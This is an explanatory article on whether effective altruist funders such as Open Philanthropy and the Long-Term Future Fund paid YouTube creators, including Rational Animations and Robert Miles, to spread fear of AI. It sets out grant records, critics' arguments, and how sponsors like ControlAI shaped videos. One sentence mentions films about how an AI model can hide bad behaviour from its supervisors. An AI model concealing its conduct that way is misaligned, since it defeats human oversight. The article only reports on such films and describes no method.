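# The claim that effective altruist funders bankroll YouTube channels about AI risk

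## The claim, the critics and the two channels

Critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers where they do the most good, say that its funders bankroll YouTube channels to spread fear of artificial intelligence. Nobody disputes that the grants exist, and the funders published them, but people disagree about what the money did. Some critics believe that the money bought a message, that viewers did not know about the funding, and that the grants are part of a larger effort to frighten the public.

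Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has done more than any other critic to document the funding. The two channels that come up most often are Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, and the channel of Robert Miles, a British science communicator.

### The movement and its funders

In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces effective altruism (EA) to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. The movement became known for comparing causes by the good they do per dollar, and its best-known recommendations were in global health, such as bed nets to prevent malaria.

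Part of the movement prioritizes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Its members reason that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a great deal. Many of them think advanced AI is the most serious such risk. They fear that people will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control those systems.

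Two funders matter most for the YouTube claim. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, but the grants at issue predate the change. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a smaller funder that pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many to individuals, to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future.

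### Robert Miles and Rational Animations

Miles first reached a large audience through Computerphile, a YouTube channel where computer scientists explain their field to the public. In the mid-2010s he gave a series of interviews there on why a highly capable machine might be dangerous even if nobody meant it to be. In one he imagined a machine whose only goal is to collect stamps and which, if capable enough, would use everything within reach to do so. In 2017 he began making videos about AI safety on his own channel, where he explains research papers and answers common objections. The LTFF has supported that work.

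Rational Animations started in the early 2020s. Its founder, who posts on EA and rationalist forums as "Writer", runs a team of animators. Several of the channel's films adapt essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. Miles narrates many of the films, which is one reason critics tend to mention the two channels together. Both had passed 100,000 subscribers by 2024.

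Open Philanthropy has recommended at least three grants to Rational Animations, worth about $3.3 million in all, to cover the cost of animating videos about AI and AI risk, as well as rationality, effective altruism and new technology more broadly. In its note on the earliest two, Open Philanthropy said it had invited applications because it wanted to fund outreach that would enlarge "the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". So the funder stated publicly that it wanted to win people over to a cause.

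### Weiss-Blatt's case

Weiss-Blatt set out the funding argument in December 2023 in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, an essay for the technology site Techdirt. She wanted to explain how human extinction had become headline news within a year of ChatGPT's release. She began with two open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, organised the first, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety organised the second, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She wrote that more than 90% of the center's money came from Open Philanthropy.

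She then used the funders' own websites and public donation databases to calculate that, across the whole field, EA organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. She also named the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Her total excluded grants for nearer-term problems such as privacy, fairness and effects on jobs. She described the result as a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and an "influence campaign" backed by tech billionaires.

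The figure has grown since. In a later post on X, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt mentioned a second summary of $883 million. She added that neither sum included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and put the overall total at "over $1 Billion". By October 2026 her total was nearly $3 billion. These totals cover a whole field, including technical research and university labs as well as communication. They also depend on who counts as EA. Including the Future of Life Institute makes a large difference, and in the 2023 essay Weiss-Blatt herself attributed nearly 90% of the institute's funds to Elon Musk.

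Her "Ultimate Guide to 'AI Existential Risk' Ecosystem" focuses on the recipients rather than the sums. It is part of a mapping project in which she has catalogued hundreds of organisations, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs, and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. She concludes that the field only looks like a popular movement.

"The AI Panic Campaign", a two-part series in Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, is about how AI safety groups test their messages. Ben's Bites, in *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, summarised its argument that the groups try different narratives on the public and aim the most effective ones at politicians, to make a fringe idea about extermination seem mainstream and severe legal restrictions seem urgent. Weiss-Blatt has said that the groups compare how people respond to messages about extinction or a moratorium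 by party, age, sex, education and occupation. Political campaigns routinely test messages in this way. The testing is good evidence that the groups want to persuade people, but it doesn't show whether they believe what they are saying.

The fourth piece, Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, accuses the movement of deceiving its recruits. Weiss-Blatt argues that EA presented itself to the public as a way to help the global poor, while its leaders cared mainly about AI and gradually drew newcomers towards that cause. She relies on a dissertation by the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing EA" from a "core EA", and on many old forum posts. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the other parts of EA mattered to him only insofar as they got people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of AI risk charities, agreed that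 "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

The quotations are damaging, and some people inside the movement had made the same complaint. Weiss-Blatt quotes several of them, including a former community builder who felt that a careers adviser had a hidden agenda to push AI work. She also quotes a 2019 guide that told EA organisers to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. But her essay applies less well to the YouTube claim than it may seem to. She alleges that the movement kept quiet about AI risk in public, whereas Open Philanthropy later paid for public videos with AI risk as a stated subject. Someone who comes to EA through Rational Animations meets the supposedly hidden cause at the start. The essay still gives critics a reason for distrust, because if leading figures once discussed which causes to show outsiders, a critic may fairly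 ask what else they chose not to show.

In the two Techdirt essays, Weiss-Blatt uses the terms "influence campaign" and, in her own quotation marks, "influence operation". Neither essay contains the word "propaganda" or mentions Miles, Rational Animations or any other YouTube channel. The claim about YouTube applies her argument about the field to two recipients of the money.

Weiss-Blatt has since applied this argument to a film herself. In April 2026, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reviewed a documentary that gives a good deal of screen time to people who expect disaster. She objected that the film presented Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as holding a middle position, even though his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk]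 community". This is stronger evidence than a funding total, because one stated purpose of the grant was to bring different groups' messages into line. However, the funder and recipient were different from those of the YouTube grants.

But in an earlier essay, from December 2025, Weiss-Blatt wrote about Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All". She reported that the group had no billionaire backer and relied on volunteers, so at least some of the most frightened people in her account reached their views without a grant.

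### How the claim spread

Weiss-Blatt's research first spread through technology media. In *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an interview for their podcast, Howell and Jarvis spoke with her about surveys, messaging and the hundreds of millions of dollars behind AI safety groups. In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited her work in a post on X and blamed American distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

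*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that Sacks made a claim that went beyond the funding data. He said that Open Philanthropy's money, which he called "propaganda money", had bought a global public relations campaign. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides the presence of EA donors, and the poll did not measure what caused respondents' opinions.

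In response, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The organisation described what it funded as "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. The spokesperson defended the purpose of the grants and did not dispute that Open Philanthropy had made them.

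Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, also spoke to Roytburg. He called the landscape "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt make it out to be, and said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt calls the ecosystem "a top down one". Her map alone cannot prove this, because organisations can have the same donor and use similar language without anyone coordinating them.

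By the spring of 2026 critics could cite a new article in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It described a drive by some people in AI safety to convince a mass audience that superintelligent AI could end civilisation. The drive included sponsorship on social media. The people it profiled included Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. He had decided that there was now plenty of research on the dangers and that the field needed people to explain it to everyone else.

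On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people who had never heard of the debate about AI and extinction wanted to know where it had come from, and they got several incompatible answers.

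Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to effective altruism (EA), which he described as an organised ideological network, before joining either company, and that the network had helped him time his announcement. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt". Trump administration officials also attacked EA. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September, and Forlini reported that opponents of regulation were attacking EA to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation.

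Critics on the left were more suspicious of the AI companies. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, an article for the feminist newsletter Spitfire News, Tenbarge (2026) called apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. The subtitle described the article as a look behind "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In October Josh Marshall, the founder of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, asked much the same question in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* He remarked that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) seemed to be everywhere, both among those building AI and among those warning about it.

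Tenbarge and Weiss-Blatt both describe rich people paying to spread fear, but they differ on who pays and why. Tenbarge describes companies that gain from the panic, while Weiss-Blatt describes philanthropists who want governments to restrict what companies may build. Grants from Open Philanthropy and the LTFF to people who make videos are evidence for Weiss-Blatt's account but little evidence for Tenbarge's.

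In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) questioned the critics' own motives. He argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation of a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign" because they wanted AI left unregulated, but conceded that many well-funded groups were working hard to get their message about AI risk to the public. If he is right about who amplified the charge, that explains its reach in September 2026. It doesn't affect whether the charge is true, just as the wealth of EA donors doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

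### Four statements in one

The claim about YouTube bundles together four statements, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. EA funders paid the channels. Grant records can settle this, along with how much they paid, when, and for what.
2. The money shaped the message. The clearest proof would be editorial control, meaning a payer's power to write, change or veto what a video says. A funder can also get the videos it wants by selection, which means choosing creators who already hold the views it hopes to spread. Selection leaves the creator's opinions alone and changes how many people hear them.
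3. The money was hidden. A funder may publish a grant on its website while the people watching the video never learn of it, so disclosure by the funder and disclosure to the viewer need separate checks. The form of payment matters as well. A grant supports a person's or channel's work in general, whereas a sponsorship pays for a particular video or for a message placed in it.
4. Together the payments form a campaign that manufactures public fear. This is the most ambitious of the four, because it needs evidence of coordination among the funders and recipients, and also evidence that the videos made people more afraid than they would otherwise have been.

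## What the funders paid, according to public records

The first of the four statements is true. Open Philanthropy paid Rational Animations, and the LTFF paid Robert Miles. Rational Animations received roughly nine times as much as Miles, and some of the figures in circulation are out of date.

### The grants to Rational Animations and Robert Miles

Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants, and the money usually comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a small group of managers chose the grants and explained many of their decisions in public reports. The fund's *September 2020* (2020), for example, lists $60,000 for Miles, the third-largest of the twelve grants in that round.

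The main grants on record are these:

| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 (two grants) | Animation costs for videos about AI and AI risk, and about rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology |
| May 2023 | Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | The same |
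| February 2024 | Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | At first €2,740,000 ($2,980,355), now €1,379,162 ($1,505,355) | The same |
| 2019 | Robert Miles | LTFF | $39,000 | Videos on AI safety |
| September 2020 | Robert Miles | LTFF | $60,000 | Videos on AI safety, and media support for AI safety organisations |
| 2022 | Robert Miles | LTFF | $82,000 | Not confirmed |
| March 2023 | Robert Miles | LTFF | $54,962 | More fellows for AISafety.info |
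| July 2023 | Robert Miles | LTFF | $121,575 | Not confirmed |

Critics who add up the LTFF's support for Miles usually arrive at about $300,000. That is the sum of four of these grants, $302,575, and leaves out the one from March 2023, which brings the total to $357,537. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the March grant as money for fellows at AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, so it did not pay for videos.

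Even the larger total is modest for five years of work. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) guessed that Miles' channel had cost about $1 million over ten years, including the value of his time. If they are roughly right, the LTFF covered around a third of the cost. It is fair to say that Open Philanthropy bankrolled Rational Animations, but the word overstates the LTFF's support for Miles.

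The $82,000 grant is harder to trace than the others because it is missing from the LTFF's report on the second half of 2021 and from the next one, which runs from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund let grantees opt out of these reports and did not name those who did. Two opted out in the first period, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, and 52 in the second, but the reports don't show whether Miles was one of them. The payment is still public. Abramovitch and Austin took their figure of about $300,000 from the Donations List Website, a public database, and the grants only add up to that much with the $82,000 included.

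The two funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and the fund's managers said in 2023 that they were trying to become more independent of it. So some of the money for Miles' later grants probably came from the same fortune that paid for Rational Animations. The 2022 percentage doesn't show where the money for his 2019 and 2020 grants came from. The LTFF was smaller then, and most of its money may have come from other people. Another large donor to the fund was Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, who gave it $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted in *July 2021*.

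In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) reported that a survey had found some of its donors were surprised by how many of its grants concerned AI risk. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, responded by changing its donation page so that donors had to actively choose a fund. It has since closed the LTFF and launched a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

### Why the totals for Rational Animations differ

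Reported totals for Rational Animations vary because Open Philanthropy changed the amount of its largest grant to the channel. It first announced €2,740,000 over two years, worth $2,980,355 at the time. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* lists €1,370,000 ($1,495,355) and notes that the amount changed in January 2025. Another update in October 2025 raised the listed amount to €1,379,162 ($1,505,355).

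Good Ventures gave no reason for the cut. The cut was exactly half of the two-year grant's value in euros, so Open Philanthropy may have cancelled the second of two equal payments. This is only a guess, and Good Ventures still described the smaller grant as lasting two years.

Open Philanthropy's support totals about $4.27 million with the first version of the 2024 grant and about $2.79 million with the latest version. A third figure, about $3.3 million, is wrong because it combines the 2021 grants with the first version of the 2024 grant but omits the $1,000,000 from May 2023. Critics who cite $4.27 million are repeating what Open Philanthropy originally announced, but the lower total matches its current records.

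Abramovitch and Austin estimated Rational Animations' funding as about $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, plus roughly 10% for smaller donors. The channel told them that the real total was higher, at $4,395,132.

If that total includes the FTX money, about $1.2 million of it is unexplained. If the 2024 grant is counted at its original size, Open Philanthropy and FTX together would have given about $4.67 million, more than the channel said it had received from everyone. Without FTX, the figure is $4.27 million, close to the channel's total. The channel may therefore have counted the 2024 grant at its original size and left out FTX, or it may have had other large donors. Only an itemised list from Rational Animations would show which.

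### Other videos that EA organisations paid for

Critics could make a stronger case by citing a much bigger channel, Kurzgesagt. The German studio's animated explainers are among the most popular educational videos on YouTube. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* announced a two-year contract worth €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) for new videos on "topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". Kurzgesagt also planned to use the money to translate existing videos into other languages.

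There were at least two more contracts. Longterm Wiki's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*, an entry in an online database of grants, dates the first contract to December 2021, then lists $3 million for short videos in March 2022 and $1.7 million for video production in May 2023. The three total more than $7 million, over twice what Open Philanthropy now lists for Rational Animations.

The description of the first contract doesn't mention AI. Improving the long-run future could include work on AI risk, but it could equally include work on pandemics, nuclear war or space settlement. The contract is good evidence that Open Philanthropy paid to spread EA ideas on YouTube, but much weaker evidence that it paid to make people afraid of AI.

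In January 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded Should We Studio $2,320,000 over two years for animated videos introducing viewers to effective altruism and related ideas, according to its *Should We Studio — Video Production*. Open Philanthropy had asked for the application, as it had with Rational Animations. It gave the studio another $245,000 in October 2023, which Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)* records as an "exit grant", a final payment as a funder ends its support.

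AI in Context fits the critics' description better, because its subject is AI risk. The channel belongs to 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice and whose largest donor has long been Open Philanthropy. Its first long film, released in 2025, dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. A member of the team told Abramovitch and Austin that the film had cost about $126,000, of which $50,750 was direct spending and the rest was staff time. A later estimate that included more for staff time was about $160,000, and the second film cost about $174,000. However, 80,000 Hours made these videos itself for its own channel, so no funder was paying an outside creator.

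The LTFF also supported other people who explain AI risk to the public. Between January 2022 and April 2023, its grants included $50,000 for a general-audience book on the threat from advanced AI, $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system, and $24,800 for outreach in France, including videos. It also gave $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast in which researchers discuss their work. These were a few of the 327 grants the fund paid out in that period, most of which went to research, training and events.

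A $98,000 grant approved in that period for Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research is more useful to critics than any of the payments to Miles. The fund had not yet paid him when the report came out. Bergal and colleagues wrote that telling the public and decision makers about catastrophic risks "could increase political support for slowing down AI". The EA fund thus stated a political aim for public communication, which Open Philanthropy never did in its notes on Rational Animations. But the planned work was mainly research and demonstrations, and the money was not for a YouTube channel.

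### Funders that only partly belong to EA

In 2025 and 2026, much of the new money for creators came from organisations that are harder to classify as effective altruist. The most important is the Future of Life Institute, which started a programme for online creators in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. At that rate it would spend $1.2 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy has given Rational Animations in most years.

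The Future of Life Institute openly pays for warnings about AI through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which takes applications for YouTube series, TikTok accounts, newsletters and podcasts. It prefers applicants who already have a following. In September 2026 it began giving priority to three subjects: the race to replace human workers and how to change course, harmful incidents involving AI, and the possibility of losing control of advanced systems.

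Whether this counts as EA money is debatable. Most of the institute's wealth came from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Elon Musk was its best-known early donor. Neither gave through Open Philanthropy or EA Funds. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development, while Open Philanthropy has taken what Fortune (2025) called "a more technical approach", including research at AI companies. However, Tallinn co-founded the institute and is a major donor to EA organisations, and the movement's website advertises the creator programme on its opportunities board as *Digital Media Accelerator*. The institute can reasonably be called an ally of EA, but a total for "EA funders" should include its budget only with a note explaining this.

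The Survival and Flourishing Fund is closer to the movement. Most of its money comes from Tallinn, and it has supported the LTFF directly. But Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing influenced Tallinn's interest in AI risk at least as much as EA did. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates from 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can, and its concern about AI predates the EA money that helped it grow. It relies mainly on private donors, several of whom got rich from cryptocurrency, and has also received grants from Open Philanthropy. In recent years it has turned from research towards warning the public.

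The funding of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that pays established YouTubers for videos about extinction risk, is the hardest to trace. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on its paid collaborations without naming its donors. In February 2023, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, was one of three people named on an LTFF grant of $72,827 for a workshop in Japan, which the AI company Conjecture organised for researchers. The grant links Miotti to EA money, but it doesn't show that EA donors pay for ControlAI's videos.

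A single creator can also have several kinds of backer. The creator of the channel SciencePetr wrote on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, that the Future of Life Institute already funded the channel and that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had commissioned three videos. The commissions are closer to sponsorship than to grants. Calling all of this "EA funding" would hide the differences between the payers and between the kinds of payment.

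Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest donors in this field, both invested early in Anthropic, which develops AI. This gives some support to people who suspect commercial motives, although it doesn't show that either man funded videos to help Anthropic. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked for comment on its article, Moskovitz's organisation, by then called Coefficient Giving, declined and Tallinn did not reply.

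### Payments that are not public

Open Philanthropy normally publishes its grants, but it explained in its note on Kurzgesagt that it only occasionally publishes pages about contractor agreements. There could be other, undisclosed contracts for videos. But the Kurzgesagt agreement it did disclose was large, which counts against the idea that it used contracts to hide its most prominent YouTube deals.

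The LTFF's reports omit some grantees and the names of others. The 52 grantees who opted out of the report for 2022 and early 2023 received $1.41 million in total. In the next report, which covers May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues left out 13 grantees, who had received $529,819, and withheld the names of another 25, who had received $790,251. Most of the anonymous recipients whose work the fund described were students and researchers. One anonymous grant from February 2023 was indirectly related to communication, providing $96,000 for three reports on how organisations concerned with the long-term future should talk about risk.

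Less is known about the newer programmes. The Future of Life Institute announces some grants individually, such as $250,000 in May 2026 for the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. But its page for the creator programme doesn't list recipients or amounts, and the $100,000 a month is a planned figure, so actual spending may have been higher or lower. The prices of ControlAI's deals with YouTubers are not public, though view counts are.

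## Whether the money shaped the videos, and whether viewers were told

Besides editorial control and selection, money can affect a video's content through self-censorship, where creators avoid, without being asked, saying something that might cost them the next grant.

Editorial control, selection and self-censorship would each leave different evidence. A contract clause, a co-writing credit or a draft with the funder's changes would show editorial control. Selection is likely if a creator held the same views before getting the money, and even more likely if the funder gave those views as a reason to pay. Self-censorship is much harder to detect because it leaves no video to examine. The best signs would be a creator dropping a subject after getting a grant or admitting to holding back.

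The evidence on Robert Miles and Rational Animations suggests that EA grantmakers mostly chose creators whose work they already favored, rather than influencing what the videos said. Other funders, notably ControlAI, had more say over content, but it is unclear whether their money came from EA donors.

### Robert Miles

Miles thought AI was dangerous long before the LTFF first paid him in 2019. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that he had decided as an undergraduate that human-level AI would probably arrive in his lifetime and "would not go well by default". He started a PhD because he assumed he would have to become a researcher to work on the problem. By 2019, he had been making videos about AI safety for several years.

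Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, also published his reasons for the 2019 grant and repeated them in the fund's September 2020 report. He liked that Miles treated AI safety as a technical problem in computer science, kept it out of politics, and wanted to interest future researchers rather than simply chase the largest possible audience. Miles often asked researchers at places like DeepMind and MIRI which concepts needed better explanations.

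These reasons suggest that the fund was choosing work it already valued more than paying to frighten the public. Habryka wanted more people to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. By 2020 the average views on Miles' videos had risen about fivefold from roughly 20,000. Habryka wrote that he would not be surprised if Miles' channel had introduced more than 15% of the past year's newcomers to the subject.

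Habryka worried that the videos could do harm by helping the field grow. He saw at least a 5% chance that growth was bad at that point, because newcomers might spread bad ideas or make coordination harder. If so, he trusted Miles to "take appropriate action". He had also written in 2019 that he didn't expect Miles to "take unilateral action". Neither remark is a condition of the grant, and the report doesn't mention script approval. But a creator who read these remarks would learn that the fund valued caution, and might become more cautious to please it.

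If Miles felt that pressure, it didn't last. He told Shapira that he had become "a little bit more political" because people's decisions now seemed to matter more than the technical questions. This was a move away from one of the qualities Habryka had praised. He also said that the people running AI companies think there is a double-digit chance of causing human extinction and are going ahead anyway. Two of the field's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic, so someone protecting his backers would be unlikely to say this. But his last grant on record dates from 2023, so he may have had less to lose when he said it.

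Miles does not seem to have replied to Weiss-Blatt directly. The closest he has come to an answer is telling Shapira that simplifying an idea never requires saying something false, and that he "can't bring [himself] to do that in a video". His remark is about accuracy in general, and a video can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the best arguments on the other side.

### Rational Animations

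The founder of Rational Animations was also committed to effective altruism before the grants, so the money didn't create the channel's interest in it. *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) announced the channel about half a year before Open Philanthropy's first grants, with a long-term mission to make "high-quality animated videos about rationality and Effective Altruism". One of the channel's first videos, narrated by Miles, was about longtermism.

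The case is weaker for AI, which the channel's mission statement didn't mention. Open Philanthropy's grant notes list AI and AI risk first among the subjects it was funding, and the channel has since made many films about them. For one of these, *Will AI kill everyone?*, jai adapted an article about the views of three pioneers of deep learning. Others explain how researchers hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, or how a model can hide bad behaviour.

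The money may have changed what Rational Animations made films about, even if it didn't change what the founder believed. The timing doesn't prove this, because ChatGPT came out a year after the first grants and made AI a much more popular subject, and many people in EA were already worried about AI. Still, a funder that pays for animation on a list of subjects gives a channel a good reason to choose one of them.

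In its notes on the 2021 grants and the 2024 grant, Open Philanthropy did not mention a right to approve scripts, a quota of AI videos or a conclusion that the videos had to reach. But the notes are only a few sentences long, and the grant agreements may contain terms that the notes leave out.

The available evidence suggests that Rational Animations controlled its own scripts. The channel once ran a contest for scripts of up to 2,500 words on "a topic of longtermist relevance", offering $5,000, an animated version of the winning script and possibly a job. It chose that topic itself, although Open Philanthropy was likely to approve of it.

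People in the movement also influenced the videos without paying. After the video on longtermism came out, EA Forum users pointed out that it had misdescribed Toby Ord's estimate of the risk to humanity this century, and Writer added a correction. One user suggested showing future drafts to the press team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Writer liked the idea. Writer seems to have acted more like a believer who wanted to explain the ideas properly than a contractor taking orders, though a critic might find this influence worrying.

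Writer has since said that the team tries hard to be accurate, puts scripts through several rounds of feedback and doesn't want to deceive anyone. Like Miles' remark, this was a general answer. Writer gave it while discussing a factual mistake, and it had nothing to do with Weiss-Blatt or funding.

Self-censorship is harder to rule out here than with Miles, because Open Philanthropy provided most of the channel's known funding. If Writer ever dropped a script to avoid upsetting the funder, there is no public trace of it.

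### ControlAI's collaborations

The clearest case of a payer shaping a script is a film that Rational Animations released in May 2025 with ControlAI. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote it with Miotti, ControlAI's founder. They adapted *The Compendium*, a long online case for taking AI risk seriously, and the channel acknowledged "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration from ControlAI".

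The film extrapolates from AI progress since 2019 to a future in which AI systems reach human level, start to improve themselves and become "incomprehensible machine gods". The narrator says humanity would then probably go extinct, because the machines would be busy reshaping the world and wouldn't think people worth the effort of keeping. The narrator adds that other futures are possible and that people can still avoid this one. At the end, viewers hear that time is running out and that they should visit ControlAI's website and "join the movement".

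So ControlAI helped write the argument and got an advertisement for its own campaign. It is less clear how different the film would have been without ControlAI. The narrator says "this subject has always been important to us", and the channel had been making films about AI risk for years. ControlAI probably had the most influence on the appeal for political action.

ControlAI's deal with SciShow, an educational channel co-founded by the author and YouTuber Hank Green, raises a different problem, because ControlAI was paying for an audience it couldn't reach by itself and for the trust those viewers had in Green. Green presented the sponsored episode, *We've Lost Control of AI*, which has had 1.8 million views. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views between them in 2025 and 2026.

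fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) objects that this was no ordinary sponsorship, in which a company buys a slot in a video about something else. "The video itself is the advertisement," its author writes. Green recommended ControlAI at the end, and the description encouraged viewers to sign up for its campaign tools. The objection is a good one even if everything in the video was true, because the subject, the message and the recommended action all suited the payer.

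But one detail in the essay counts against tight control by ControlAI. When Green read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, he left out the word "extinction", which ControlAI's own web page used three times. The essay suggests that the milder wording may have been meant to attract more clicks. Green may also have been uncomfortable with the word.

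Green's own views make that plausible. He told The Washington Post, whose article the Inquirer reprinted, that he wanted to show viewers a variety of opinions on AI. He said he took them all seriously but leaned towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI therefore paid a presenter who doubted its main claim, so the selection of presenters who already agreed with the funder doesn't explain this video well. Green didn't say in the published remarks whether ControlAI could approve the script.

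Green said he had also done interviews without a sponsor, including one with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. That interview is one of the videos the critical essay complains about. If Green is right, no sponsor paid for some of his most sympathetic coverage of AI risk.

### Programmes that train creators

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week residential programme in San Francisco, required 60% of what fellows posted during the programme to be about AI's effects on society, the Inquirer reported. The rule gave the organisers control over the subject of those posts, but automation at work counted as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could follow it without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, covers AI mainly in relation to jobs.

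The organisers could also influence fellows in gentler ways. *The Frame Fellowship*, an advertisement on the EA movement's opportunities board, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend, mentoring from Miles and others, and "continued funding" afterwards. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the Frame Fellowship founder's account of the first cohort, reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows got money or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups. ControlAI was already a partner in the programme, according to an applicant's fundraising page on Manifund.

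A fellow who wanted to make a living from AI videos would therefore have known who was likely to pay and what those funders cared about. Self-censorship seems more likely in this case than in any of the others, but that is an inference from the incentives, and the fellows quoted in these accounts said the programme helped their careers.

Besides selecting creators, Frame was partly teaching them the views it hoped they would pass on, since most of the first cohort had been new to the vocabulary of AI safety. For the second cohort, which began in August 2026, "past AI safety engagement" was one of several things the organisers looked for, according to Frame Fellowship's *Meet the fellows*. The founder also planned a track that would place fellows inside AI safety organisations to "amplify your messages", which sounds more like public relations than education.

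A looser programme had similar results. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, partly funded by MIRI, where nearly 60 creators lived rent-free on condition that they posted a short video every day. The videos could be about anything as long as they weren't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed", and the organisers repeatedly told the creators that they didn't have to talk about AI. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said he would encourage videos arguing against extinction risk, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that did so.

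Fernandez said that even without a rule, there would "always be some incentive to agree" if fellows thought the organisers were cool. Some fellows were already worried about extinction when they arrived, and others may have found the arguments convincing. Not all the videos were hostile to the AI industry. One of the most successful, with more than 6 million views, debunked claims about how much water data centres use.

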